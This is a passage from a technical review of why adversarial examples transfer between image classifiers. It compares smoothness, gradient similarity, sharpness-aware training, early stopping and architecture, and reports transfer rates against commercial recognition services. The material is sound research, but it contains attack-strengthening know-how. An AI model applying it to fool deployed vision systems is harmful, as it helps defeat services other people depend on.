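Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises as the source model becomes smoother and as the two models' gradients become more similar. However, it can be above zero only if the cosine similarity between the gradients exceeds 0.5 on every image, and the highest average they report between a ResNet18 and a VGG16 is 0.224. The bound therefore does not guarantee any transfer between these networks, and the support for the explanation comes from their experiments.

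### Why transfer rises and then falls

They trained ResNet18 source models on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 source models on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using seven adversarial training budgets for each. As the budget grew, smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, while gradient similarity with standard receiving models fell gradually. They infer that transfer rises while the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity, and falls once the source model can get little smoother.

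Training against the worst perturbation of size ε makes the loss smoother because it penalises curvature. If the loss is at a minimum for some image, that perturbation raises it by about ½σε², where σ is the largest curvature of the loss at that image.

Their tests on commercial image-recognition services show the rise and fall. The table gives untargeted success rates for ImageNette source models, with the attacker's L-infinity budget in the column headings:

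| Source model | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.6% | 52.2% | 30.0% | 53.8% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget of 1 | 35.0% | 82.6% | 38.2% | 60.4% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget of 5 | 15.6% | 60.0% | 22.2% | 53.4% |

At the smaller attack budget, the most robust source model did worse than the standard one. At the larger budget, it did better against Alibaba's service and about as well against Baidu's. This fits the smoothness explanation, because an attacker who moves further from the original image depends more on the gradient keeping its direction. But the shared-feature account predicts the same shift, since a larger perturbation can reverse the more robust features that source model relies on.

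Zhang and colleagues attribute the falling similarity to a change in the training data. Ordinary photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and adversarial training adds images from outside that part. If this makes gradients diverge, other changes to the training data should have the same effect, so they tested four common ones. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, cutmix pastes part of one image into another, cutout masks part of an image, and label smoothing gives every wrong class a small share of the label.

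All four methods reduced the average cosine between a CIFAR-10 source model and a standard VGG16, from 0.141 with ordinary training to 0.103 with cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with cutmix and 0.035 with mixup. Two random directions in a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.018, so the cutmix and mixup values are only about twice what chance would give. At an attack budget of 8/255, the strongest version of each method also reduced untargeted transfer to VGG16, from 71.4% to 53.1% for cutout, 46.8% for label smoothing, 27.6% for mixup and 15.7% for cutmix.

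Label smoothing made the source models smoother on both datasets, but their adversarial examples transferred worse. A smooth gradient doesn't help if it points in a direction that doesn't affect the receiving model, so smoothness cannot explain transfer without some reason for the two models' gradients to align.

Gradient alignment at the original image is not enough for transfer either. When VGG16 was also trained with mixup, its gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.160 with those of a mixup source model and 0.038 with those of a standard one. But the standard source model fooled it more often, 69.3% of the time against 54.4%. Mixup mostly made the loss of the CIFAR-10 source models rougher, so their gradients may have matched VGG16's only very close to the original image.

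The data-shift hypothesis is also compatible with the shared-feature account. Networks trained on different data may have dissimilar gradients because they learned different features.

### Penalising large gradients

Zhang and colleagues next tried to make source models smoother without changing the training images. They used four methods:

- Input gradient regularisation adds the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image to the training loss.
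- Input Jacobian regularisation penalises the gradients of the network's raw class scores instead.
- Explicit gradient regularisation penalises the loss gradient with respect to the network's weights.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which Crawford and colleagues also used, avoids weights where the loss is sharp.

They also combined SAM with each of the input penalties. For a ResNet18 source model and a standard VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

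| Training of the source model | Average cosine with VGG16 | Untargeted transfer, 4/255 | Untargeted transfer, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Slight adversarial training | 0.139 | 50.3% | 82.7% |
| Input gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Weight gradient penalty | 0.153 | 52.5% | 87.1% |
| Input Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
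| SAM and input gradient penalty | 0.153 | 58.2% | 95.5% |
| SAM and input Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

The input gradient penalty left the cosine almost unchanged but raised transfer by nearly 22 percentage points at a budget of 8/255. This is good evidence that something besides alignment at the original image affects transfer, and smoothness is the obvious candidate. The comparison between the two input penalties also fits this explanation. The Jacobian penalty aligned gradients better and gave 10 points more transfer at 4/255, but the gradient penalty gave slightly more at 8/255, where the attacker moves further.

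Gradient similarity was still the better predictor of transfer across all the source models. For eight receiving models at three attack budgets each, similarity correlated more strongly with success than smoothness did in 22 of the 24 cases. The two exceptions were both at the largest budget on CIFAR-10. Together, similarity and smoothness accounted for between 69% and 92% of the variation in success rates. The 24 cases reuse the same source models, so they aren't independent, but they suggest that smoothness supplements gradient similarity rather than replacing it.

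The SAM results also show that smoothness alone does not explain transfer. The input penalties made the loss much smoother with respect to the image than SAM did, yet SAM source models beat the input gradient penalty in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, the SAM models lost 21 of 24. Zhang and colleagues attribute SAM's success to better gradient alignment with models trained in many different ways. They suggest that a SAM network behaves a little like an average of many networks, but they call this speculative.

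One proposal is that vision transformers are poor source models partly because their usual training relies on heavy data augmentation. With an attack budget of 16/255, adversarial examples made on a standard ViT-B/16 fooled six convolutional models between 23.8% and 50.0% of the time, while those made on a version trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) fooled them between 40.5% and 75.2%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of SAM or augmentation, because the standard version had also been pretrained on a larger dataset, whereas the SAM version had been trained from scratch.

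The gradient penalties do not isolate smoothness either. For a small L2 budget ε, the worst loss that adversarial training considers is approximately

ℓ(x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓ ℓ(x, y)‖

Input gradient regularisation minimises exactly this when the weight on its penalty is ε. It therefore discourages features that small changes to the image can reverse, much as adversarial training does. Zhang and colleagues found that source models trained with either input penalty had gradients especially similar to those of adversarially trained models. The large gain from the gradient penalty could come from smoother loss, a different choice of features, or both.

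### Early stopping and flat minima

Adversarial examples can also transfer less well if the source model trains for too long. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, and measured transfer to ten other networks throughout. Transfer to each of the ten was highest between epochs 51 and 55. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the average success rate was 70.2% for a source model stopped at its best epoch and 56.1% for one trained to the end.

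In 2021, Philipp Benz and colleagues, and separately Vikram Nitin, explained this with the hypothesis that a network learns mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later. Stopping training early would then leave a source model with a larger share of robust features, which would transfer better.

Gubri and colleagues tested this hypothesis by training one source model on each of two datasets that Ilyas and colleagues built, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust features. They then used each model to attack ten ordinary networks. If the hypothesis were right, attacks from the model trained on robust features should transfer less as training continued, and attacks from the other model should transfer more. Instead, transfer from both models peaked around epochs 50 to 100 and then fell, as it did for a source model trained on ordinary images.

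They then reversed the test, using an ordinary source model to attack one network trained on the robust dataset and three trained on different non-robust datasets. Attacks from the same stage of the source model's training worked best against all four. If early stopping had merely replaced the source model's non-robust features with robust ones, its attacks should have worked less well against the three networks trained on non-robust datasets.

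These results count strongly against a simple exchange of robust for non-robust features, but less strongly against feature explanations in general. Crawford and colleagues found that ordinary training on the robust dataset can bring non-robust features back, so it is an imperfect control. A network might also learn widely shared features first and features peculiar to itself later, whether or not they are robust, which would produce a peak on every dataset. Gubri and colleagues infer how similar two networks' representations are from how well perturbations transfer between them, so their tests can't show whether the networks actually shared more features at the peak.

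Their own explanation concerns the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. The usual schedule divided the rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and transfer peaked immediately after each reduction. When they instead made a single reduction at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with the reduction, although the peak was smaller for epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, there was no peak. The timing of the peak therefore depends more on the learning rate than on how many epochs the network has had to learn features.

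The sharpness of the loss changed at the same times as transfer. Sharpness here means how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, whereas smoothness in Zhang and colleagues' sense concerns changes to the image. Gubri and colleagues measured sharpness using the Hessian with respect to the weights, taking its largest eigenvalue for the sharpest direction and its trace for the total over all directions. Both fell abruptly when the learning rate fell, then slowly rose again as transfer declined. Gubri and colleagues propose that continued training settles the network into a deep, narrow minimum whose representation is too specific to that network.

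To test whether flatter minima make better source models, they trained networks with SAM and several related methods. SAM worked best when it kept the loss low over an unusually wide range of weights, with a radius of 0.3 instead of the original 0.05. These are the average success rates of ResNet-50 source models against ten receiving models, with an attack budget of 4/255:

| Training of the source model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
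|---|---|---|
| Standard, full length | 56.1% | 17.8% |
| Standard, stopped early | 70.2% | 20.0% |
| Slight adversarial training | 62.5% | 49.7% |
| SAM with a large radius | 85.5% | 48.8% |

Early stopping helped much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the decline late in training explains only a small part of SAM's benefit on ImageNet. Better classification does not explain the benefit, because a ResNet-18 trained with SAM's large radius was a better source model than one given standard training, even though it classified fewer ordinary images correctly (67.9% compared with 69.8%). Stronger weight decay, another common way of regularising a network, made transfer worse.

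These experiments still don't show what a flat minimum changes inside the network. Crawford and colleagues later found that SAM removes weaknesses specific to one network without making the shared features more robust. This suggests that attacks on a SAM-trained network rely more on the shared features.

### Better search or different features

A model can be smooth without relying on robust features. A linear feature has the same gradient everywhere, so its curvature is zero even if a tiny perturbation can reverse its sign. The earlier models that add up 400 coordinates are smooth but use only non-robust features. Smoothing a source model could help the attacker exploit shared features more fully without making any of them more robust. Alternatively, the training that produces smoothness could change which features the source model uses.

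One way to separate these possibilities is to keep the source model fixed and improve only the search for perturbations. Several recent attacks do this by searching for perturbed images around which the source model's loss hardly changes. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) compares computing a perturbation to training a model, and trying the perturbation on another network to testing that model on new data. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) treats a sharp peak in the loss as a sign of overfitting to the source model, but cautions that the loss must also be high, because images in a flat region of low loss don't fool the model.

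*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) applies the same idea to attacks on several source models at once. Its theory and experiments support the claim that flatness improves transfer when the difference between the source and receiving models is held constant. Because of that condition, shared features could still determine how well a flat solution transfers. The experiments also suggest that the attacker should look for the worst nearby point separately for each source model, because one point chosen for the whole group may not be the worst for any of them.

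Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet results allow a rough comparison between improving the attack's search and changing the source model's training. At a budget of 4/255, a basic attack using the standard source model succeeded 17.8% of the time. Smoothing the gradient locally raised the success rate to 24.9%, and looking for a flat region around the perturbed image raised it to 26.2%. Randomly resizing the image at each step raised it to 47.0%, almost as high as the 48.8% that the basic attack reached using the SAM source model. Resizing is not pure smoothing, but it leaves the source model's weights unchanged, so the standard model must already have contained most of what the attacker needed to match SAM's result.

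SAM still helped when the attack included random resizing, raising success from 47.0% to 72.5%. That gain could come from different features or from roughness that resizing doesn't remove.

How good a source model appears also depends on the attack, as Springer and colleagues found when they changed the attack's loss. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with a perturbation limit of 8/255, strong label smoothing reduced transfer to VGG16 by 24.6 percentage points with an ordinary gradient attack, but by only 5.9 points with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

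A more decisive experiment would freeze a standard source model and smooth only the gradient that the attacker follows, by averaging it over copies of the image with small random noise. The experimenter would adjust the noise until the curvature matched that of a source model trained to be smooth, then compare how well adversarial examples from the two models transfer. If they transferred equally well, better search would be enough to explain the benefit of smooth training. If those from the smoothly trained model transferred better, a change in its features would become the more likely explanation.

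The noise would have to be small, because averaging can also erase features. To check that it hasn't, the experimenter could average the frozen network's penultimate-layer values on ordinary images over the same noise, then test whether the averages stay close to the original values and predict the classes equally well.

The experimenter could then make one relabelled dataset with the frozen model's raw gradients and another with its averaged gradients, and train a second architecture on each. If the smoothed perturbations transferred better and training on them also gave higher accuracy on ordinary images, smoothing would have helped the attacker reach predictive features that the models share. If they transferred better but accuracy did not improve, the extra transfer would probably come from a weakness the models share for some other reason.

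## Transfer rates between architectures and training methods

A better attack or a better source model can greatly raise transfer between two architectures, so a single transfer rate is weak evidence of how much two models have in common. To compare architectures, researchers attack every model in a set and test each model's adversarial examples on all the others. If the shared-feature account is right, transfer rates should be highest between models that have learned the most similar non-robust features.

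### How to read a matrix of transfer rates

A matrix of transfer rates usually has a row for each source model and a column for each receiving model. Each cell gives the share of the source model's adversarial examples that fool the receiving model. The diagonal gives this share for the source model itself or for a separately trained copy. Some matrices instead list the receiving model's accuracy on these examples, so a lower number means more transfer.

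Transfer rates depend heavily on the attack. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, an attack designed for transfer succeeded far more often than a plain one from the same ResNet-50, so a low rate can mean that the attack missed weaknesses the models share. The ranking of model pairs may be more stable than the rates. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) scored pairs of ImageNet models by how well attacks transferred between them. For eight of the models, the scores from two attack methods had a correlation of 0.98.

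Transfer rates also depend on perturbation size. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports that small perturbations fooled their source models but transferred poorly. Very large perturbations cause errors in almost any model, which hides differences in transfer between pairs of models.

A fair matrix also leaves out images that either model misclassifies before the attack. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) uses 1,000 images for each pair of models, all of which both models classified correctly. This doesn't completely remove the effect of accuracy, because a weak model may have small margins even on the images it gets right. Hwang and colleagues therefore also included only models with an ImageNet accuracy between 79% and 83%.

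Experimenters may have to resize a perturbed image to fit the receiving model's input size, which can damage a finely patterned perturbation. Mahmood and colleagues tested two versions of the vision transformer ViT-L-16, one for images 224 pixels wide and the other for images 512 pixels wide. Adversarial examples transferred 64.5% of the time from the smaller input size to the larger, and 43.4% in the other direction. Between ViT-L-16 and ViT-B-16, which has half as many layers, the rates were 89.1% and 90.9% when both used 224 pixels. Changing the input size reduced transfer more than changing the depth did, although the two versions of ViT-L-16 may also have learned somewhat different features.

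Some published transfer matrices contain implausible numbers. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) tested 14 attacks on 20 older convolutional networks. Direct attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on average, but eight of the 14 attacks averaged 92% to 94% after transfer, even though attacking a model directly should work at least as well as attacking it through another model. One common attack also transferred more often in its targeted version (75%) than in its untargeted version (46%), which is impossible under the usual definitions if the examples are the same, and unlikely otherwise. The absolute rates in this matrix therefore deserve little weight.

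### Targeted and untargeted transfer

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* was the first large study of transfer on ImageNet. It used three ResNets of different depths, a VGG-16 and a GoogLeNet, and 100 images that all five models classified correctly. For targeted attacks, it gave each image a hand-picked wrong class that was far in meaning from the right one.

They then attacked each network separately, and afterwards attacked four networks at once and tried the result on the fifth. The table gives the best transfer rate that any single source model achieved against each receiving model, followed by the rate for the other four combined:

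| Receiving model | Untargeted, best single source | Untargeted, four sources | Targeted, best single source | Targeted, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

Untargeted attacks from single source models transferred between 61% and 95% of the time, while targeted attacks transferred at most 4% of the time. The networks share more evidence for particular classes than this low targeted rate suggests. Targeted perturbations made using four networks caused a fifth, which the attacker had no access to, to give the chosen class in 11% to 46% of cases, while random noise never did.

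The combined perturbations were somewhat larger, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 brightness levels compared with 23 for a single source. Size does not explain the improvement, because enlarging the single-source perturbations hardly helped. More likely, the combined perturbations transferred better because each had to work on four networks at once, so the attacker couldn't rely on the peculiarities of any one of them. Later attacks, such as Springer and colleagues' attack on DenseNet121, achieved much higher targeted transfer from a single standard source, so the low rates of 2016 were partly due to the earlier attacks' failure to find perturbations that transfer.

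The untargeted rates show little sign of architectural families. Adversarial examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, while those made on the two deeper ResNets fooled it 82% and 79% of the time. The perturbations may have been large enough to hide any family pattern. Their root-mean-square size was above 16 pixel levels, which is more than an L-infinity budget of 16/255 allows, and later studies treat that budget as generous. A family pattern does appear in the targeted attacks that used four source models. These attacks succeeded 38% to 46% of the time against a ResNet, when the sources included the other two ResNets. They succeeded 24% of the time against VGG-16 and 11% against GoogLeNet, when the sources included no close relative.

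The researchers also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose models, training data and list of labels they did not know. They judged that Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the picture to 57% of the targeted examples computed on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those computed on four networks. The labels were close to the attacker's chosen class for only 2% and 18%, respectively. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer to a system that someone else built for a different set of labels, but the labels they receive there are usually not close to the attacker's chosen class.

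### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Mahmood and colleagues compared three kinds of models. Vision transformers (ViT) use attention to relate the patches of an image to each other. Big Transfer models (BiT) are convolutional networks pretrained on a very large image collection and then adapted to a smaller one, as vision transformers usually are. The third kind was conventional ResNets. For each pair of models, Mahmood and colleagues tried three untargeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and reported the highest transfer rate. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for two models of each kind, with source models in the rows. The diagonal shows transfer to an independently trained copy.

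| Source model | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | BiT-50x1 | BiT-101x3 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 99.6% | 88.9% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 42.5% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| BiT-50x1 | 10.9% | 5.7% | 100.0% | 51.4% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| BiT-101x3 | 20.3% | 13.7% | 75.9% | 100.0% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-56 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
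| ResNet-164 | 8.1% | 5.0% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 83.6% | 85.7% |

Transfer rates ranged from 51.4% to 88.9% between two models of the same kind, and from 5.0% to 45.0% between models of different kinds. The lowest rates may not show any transfer, because random noise of the same size can also cause a few errors. Attributing a 5% rate to the direction of the perturbation requires a comparison with such noise.

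Architecture alone does not explain the division between the groups. BiT models and ResNets are both convolutional, but their adversarial examples transferred to each other only 7.0% to 22.5% of the time. Adversarial examples from the vision transformers fooled BiT-50x1 about twice as often as those from the ResNets did, and BiT-101x3 about four times as often. The transformers and BiT models were both pretrained on a much larger image collection, which could explain their shared weaknesses. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not include the same architecture with and without pretraining.

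The groups are also less distinct on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was twice as large. Adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 fooled BiT-50x1 55.3% of the time, while those made on a much bigger BiT model fooled it only 28.0% of the time. So examples made on a model from the same family don't always transfer best.

A single perturbation can fool two models even when attacks transfer poorly between them. Mahmood and colleagues built a defence that chose at random between a vision transformer and a BiT model for every image, then attacked it using a weighted sum of the two models' gradients. The attack succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 91.8% on ImageNet. Since each rate is an average over the two models, a single perturbation must have fooled both on at least 48% of the CIFAR-10 images and 84% of the ImageNet images. But this is poor evidence of shared features, since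 the attacker could fit two unrelated perturbations into the same budget, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their linear and quadratic models. The four-source attack on ImageNet is better evidence because it was also tested on a network that was not used to create it.

### Which design choices predict transfer

With eight models, it is hard to tell which difference between two networks matters. Hwang and colleagues measured transfer between all 2,346 pairs of 69 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an ordinary attack of 50 gradient steps. For each pair they calculated

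S(A, B) = log(the average transfer rate from A to B and from B to A, in per cent)

The score uses the natural logarithm, so it is about 4.6 if every adversarial example transfers, 3.9 if half do, and 2.3 if a tenth do. It averages the two directions of transfer, so it cannot show whether examples transfer better in one direction.

The researchers described each network by 13 design choices, such as its activation function, and trained a statistical model to predict a pair's score from the choices on which the two networks differed. They then shuffled the data for one choice at a time to see how much the predictions changed. The basic type of network (convolutional, transformer, fully connected or hybrid) mattered most. The design of the first layers and the size of the input image mattered about as much as the kind of normalisation, the activation function or the use of attention. Using a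 form of convolution that needs less computation, as many efficient networks do, made little difference.

When the 69 networks were sorted into ten clusters by their scores, one cluster contained plain vision transformers that cut the image into patches 16 pixels wide, and two networks that cut it the same way but use fully connected layers instead of attention. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, shared a cluster with Swin-T, a transformer that also starts with patches of four pixels. A vision transformer with patches of 32 pixels was in a cluster made up mostly of convolutional networks.

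The first layers plausibly matter because they determine which fine patterns reach the rest of the network. If two networks let through the same fine patterns, they could learn the same non-robust features from them. This would also explain why networks with different later layers can be vulnerable to the same perturbations.

Resizing could explain part of this pattern, however. Hwang and colleagues resized the perturbed image whenever two networks used different input sizes, and input size was among the five most characteristic properties of six of the ten clusters. Networks with the same input size may have scored as more similar because the adversarial examples passed between them were not degraded by resizing. Repeating the analysis on only the networks that take 224-pixel images would show how much of the pattern remains without resizing.

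### Differences in training

Hwang and colleagues also kept the architecture fixed and varied the training. They compared copies of ResNet-50 and of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, that differed only in their random starting weights, in settings such as the learning rate, or in the whole training method. The methods included different ways of altering the training images, learning from another network's answers, and learning without labels. Converting the average scores back into percentages gives these typical transfer rates:

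| What differed between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Training settings | 57% | 68% |
| Training method | 26% | 31% |

Across all 69 architectures, the typical transfer rate was 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that training adds less diversity than architecture does. But ResNet-50's rate had already fallen from 69% to 26%, most of the total drop, without any change of architecture. The further fall to 15% cannot be attributed to architecture alone, because the 69 networks were also trained differently. However, the training methods in the ResNet-50 comparison were unusually varied. One network had learned from a billion unlabelled images, whereas the set of 69 excluded networks trained on extra data.

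*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* gives training an even larger role. It compares ordinary supervised classifiers with models trained without labels by contrastive learning, masked image modelling or diffusion. A simple linear classifier was added to each model, and all of them were attacked through the same classification loss. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples transferred well between a supervised ResNet-50, DenseNet and Inception-v3, but poorly between models trained by different methods. Only the comparison between supervised and contrastive learning comes close to isolating the effect of training, because the masked-image model was a transformer and the diffusion model had its own architecture. The supervised and contrastive models compared were both ResNets, although the paper's main text and appendix disagree about the size of the contrastive one.

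A second experiment concerned the loss that an attacker tries to raise. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, perturbations that raised the contrastive loss had little effect on the classification loss, and the reverse was also true. The researchers then simplified the contrastive attack step by step and measured classification accuracy each time:

| Attack | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.5% |
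| Full contrastive loss | 70.3% |
| Contrastive loss without random image changes or extra layers | 59.8% |
| Moving the model's internal values away from those for the original image | 33.2% |
| Classification loss | 0.8% |

The researchers take the poor transfer as a sign that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. However, the full contrastive attack lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points, while a simpler attack that also used no class labels lowered it by 45. How well a perturbation transfers from one objective to another therefore depends on how the attacker formulates the objective as well as on what the models have learned.

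Together, the two studies suggest that the data alone do not determine which weaknesses networks share. Ilyas and colleagues' argument requires only that networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features. This tendency seems strong when networks have the same architecture and training method, and much weaker when either differs.

### Can shared features explain the pattern?

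High transfer between related models fits the shared-feature account if architecture and training influence which of the available features a network learns. Adding this assumption is reasonable, since a network that starts by averaging over large patches may never learn a texture that another network learns easily. But it weakens the original claim. ViT-L-16 and BiT-50x1 are both more than 97% accurate on CIFAR-10, yet perturbations computed on at least one of them seldom fool the other.

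Asymmetric transfer is harder to explain. Adversarial examples made on ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-50x1 42.5% of the time, but those made on BiT-50x1 fooled ViT-L-16 only 5.7% of the time. The models' shared features are the same in both directions, so overlap alone doesn't explain the difference. The shared-features explanation must add either that one model uses most of the other's features plus additional ones, as in the earlier example with nested coordinates, or that the two models weight the same features differently.

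Nesting explains the results well for one of Mahmood and colleagues' models, a hybrid that combines a ResNet with transformer layers. If the hybrid uses both convolutional and transformer features, its perturbations should fool both kinds of models, while perturbations from either kind should affect only some of the features it uses. Its perturbations fooled BiT-50x1 61.0% of the time and ViT-L-16 51.5% of the time. Perturbations from those models fooled the hybrid 4.7% and 30.3% of the time, respectively.

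Klause and Bunzel, however, found that AlexNet, a small network from 2012, was the best source model for eight of the 14 attacks, and that the largest RegNet was the easiest network to fool with all 14. Larger networks presumably learn more features than smaller ones, which should make them better sources and harder to fool. Klause and Bunzel's absolute rates are doubtful, but Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler models were better sources. Which of two models is the better source can even change with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B-16 fooled ResNet-56 more often than the reverse (13.9% against 9.0%), but on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it did so less often (9.0% against 22.2%). If the CIFAR-10 result is explained by the transformer having the larger set of features, then the explanation must also cover why the ResNet has the larger set on CIFAR-100.

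Differences in features are not the only possible explanation for asymmetry. A model with a rough loss surface makes a poor source even if it is easy to fool, and a model with small margins is easy to fool whatever it has learned. Retraining could separate these explanations from nesting, in which the hybrid uses all of BiT-50x1's features and more. If the features are nested, each architecture should learn something useful from the other's perturbations, even though transfer is one-sided. If BiT-50x1 is merely a poor source whose perturbations exploit its own quirks, a new hybrid trained on them should learn very little.

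The shared-features account allows so many additions that it risks becoming circular. It attributes high transfer to shared features and low transfer to different ones, so if transfer is the only evidence of which features two models share, no matrix of transfer rates could contradict it. Hwang and colleagues define the similarity of two networks by transfer, and acknowledge that they have no true measure of similarity to check it against. This definition suits their purpose of finding networks that work well in combination, but their clusters are not independent evidence that shared features cause transfer.

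Averaging two networks' outputs provides a check that involves no attack, because it should remove more errors when the networks make different errors on ordinary images. Pairs with lower transfer did benefit more from averaging, with a correlation of −0.32. This suggests that transfer reflects some similarity in how networks classify ordinary images, but transfer accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the benefit.

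The retraining results in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, described earlier, are stronger evidence. Perturbations from the contrastive model were of little use to models trained by other methods, and adversarial examples transferred poorly between these methods. The first finding doesn't depend on whether any model was fooled, so its agreement with the second supports the shared-feature account. However, the results cover only four training methods, and differences in architecture could have affected both findings.

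Klause and Bunzel compared how networks' activations varied across the same images and found no consistent relationship between this measure of internal similarity and transfer. Most of their transfer rates were so close together that even a good measure would have had little variation to predict. Similar activations might also reflect robust features, such as an animal's shape, which small perturbations hardly change.

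The account needs a measure of which non-robust features two models both use on unperturbed images. A researcher could pick out a feature inside the source model that predicts the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Photographs of cats differ naturally in how strongly they show such a feature. If the receiving model uses it too, its confidence in "cat" should rise and fall with the feature across those photographs, after adjusting for visible properties such as pose and shape. The researcher could combine the results over many features to predict the transfer rate for each pair before attacking either model. All the networks would have to use the same input size, and the analysis would have to adjust for how well each source's attacks transfer in general and how easily each receiving model makes errors. Failed predictions would be evidence against the account that a transfer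 matrix alone could not provide.

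## Whether models make the same mistake

Untargeted transfer rates count any misclassification by the receiving model, whichever wrong class it chose. If transfer comes from shared features, the receiving model should usually make the same mistake as the source model, meaning that it chooses the same wrong class. General damage to the image should instead scatter the errors across classes.

### How often models would agree anyway

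Goodfellow and colleagues measured this agreement on handwritten digits, using adversarial examples from a deep network. When a linear classifier also misclassified an example, it gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a shallow network of a very different kind, the figure was 54.3%. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, it would be only 11%.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports a similar effect on ImageNet, where each image has 999 possible wrong classes. When two networks both misclassified an image perturbed using VGG-16, they predicted the same wrong class 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair. The highest figure was for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, while VGG-16 itself matched the other networks only 17% to 23% of the time. Related networks may make the same mistake because they share features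 or because they respond similarly to a damaged image.

Damaged images produce some errors more often than others, so an even spread of errors is a poor baseline for how often two models would make the same mistake by chance. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) tested seven networks on 19,025 images that all seven classified correctly. In about 71% of successful transfers, the receiving model's wrong answer was one of the four classes it had ranked just below the correct one for the unperturbed image. When the image showed a dog or another canine, 84.6% of the errors were other canine classes, which make up 13% of all classes.

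Two models can make the same mistake a good deal of the time just because they share a runner-up, the class each ranks second. Suppose half of the errors that damage causes in each model go to the runner-up, and the rest are spread evenly over the other eight wrong classes. If the models err independently, they would choose the same wrong class 28% of the time when both err.

Visible content can also lead models to the same wrong class. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) shows attacked images that every tested model misclassified in the same way, including a ship in the air classified as a plane and an ambulance classified as a truck. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), pairs of robust classifiers chose the same category for 67.2% of specially optimised images, but they agreed with individual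 people just as often (67.3%). These figures cover all answers, not only errors, but they suggest that agreement between models need not come from patterns that people can't see.

Targeted attacks give a cleaner test of whether models make the same mistake. If the experimenter picks the target class at random, it is unlikely to be the obvious second choice for the image, and damage to the image should not make models more likely to predict it.

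### Measuring same and different mistakes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, mainly studied which wrong class models predict when they are fooled. They used three datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and STL-10 (larger photographs, but only 5,000 training images). They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, and VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on the other two.

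They trained each architecture three times, twice from the same starting weights and once from different ones. They also tested perturbations on earlier versions of the source model, saved during its training. The attacks took either one gradient step or ten, and limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on STL-10. For each comparison, they used 2,000 images that all the models classified correctly, and counted only the perturbed images that fooled the source model. The receiving model could then classify the image correctly, make the same mistake as the source model or make a different one.

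Most of the receiving models' errors were the same mistakes the source model made. Across receiving models, the fooling rate and the same-mistake rate had a correlation above 0.99 in every case in the main comparison. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that perturbations contain non-robust features of specific classes.

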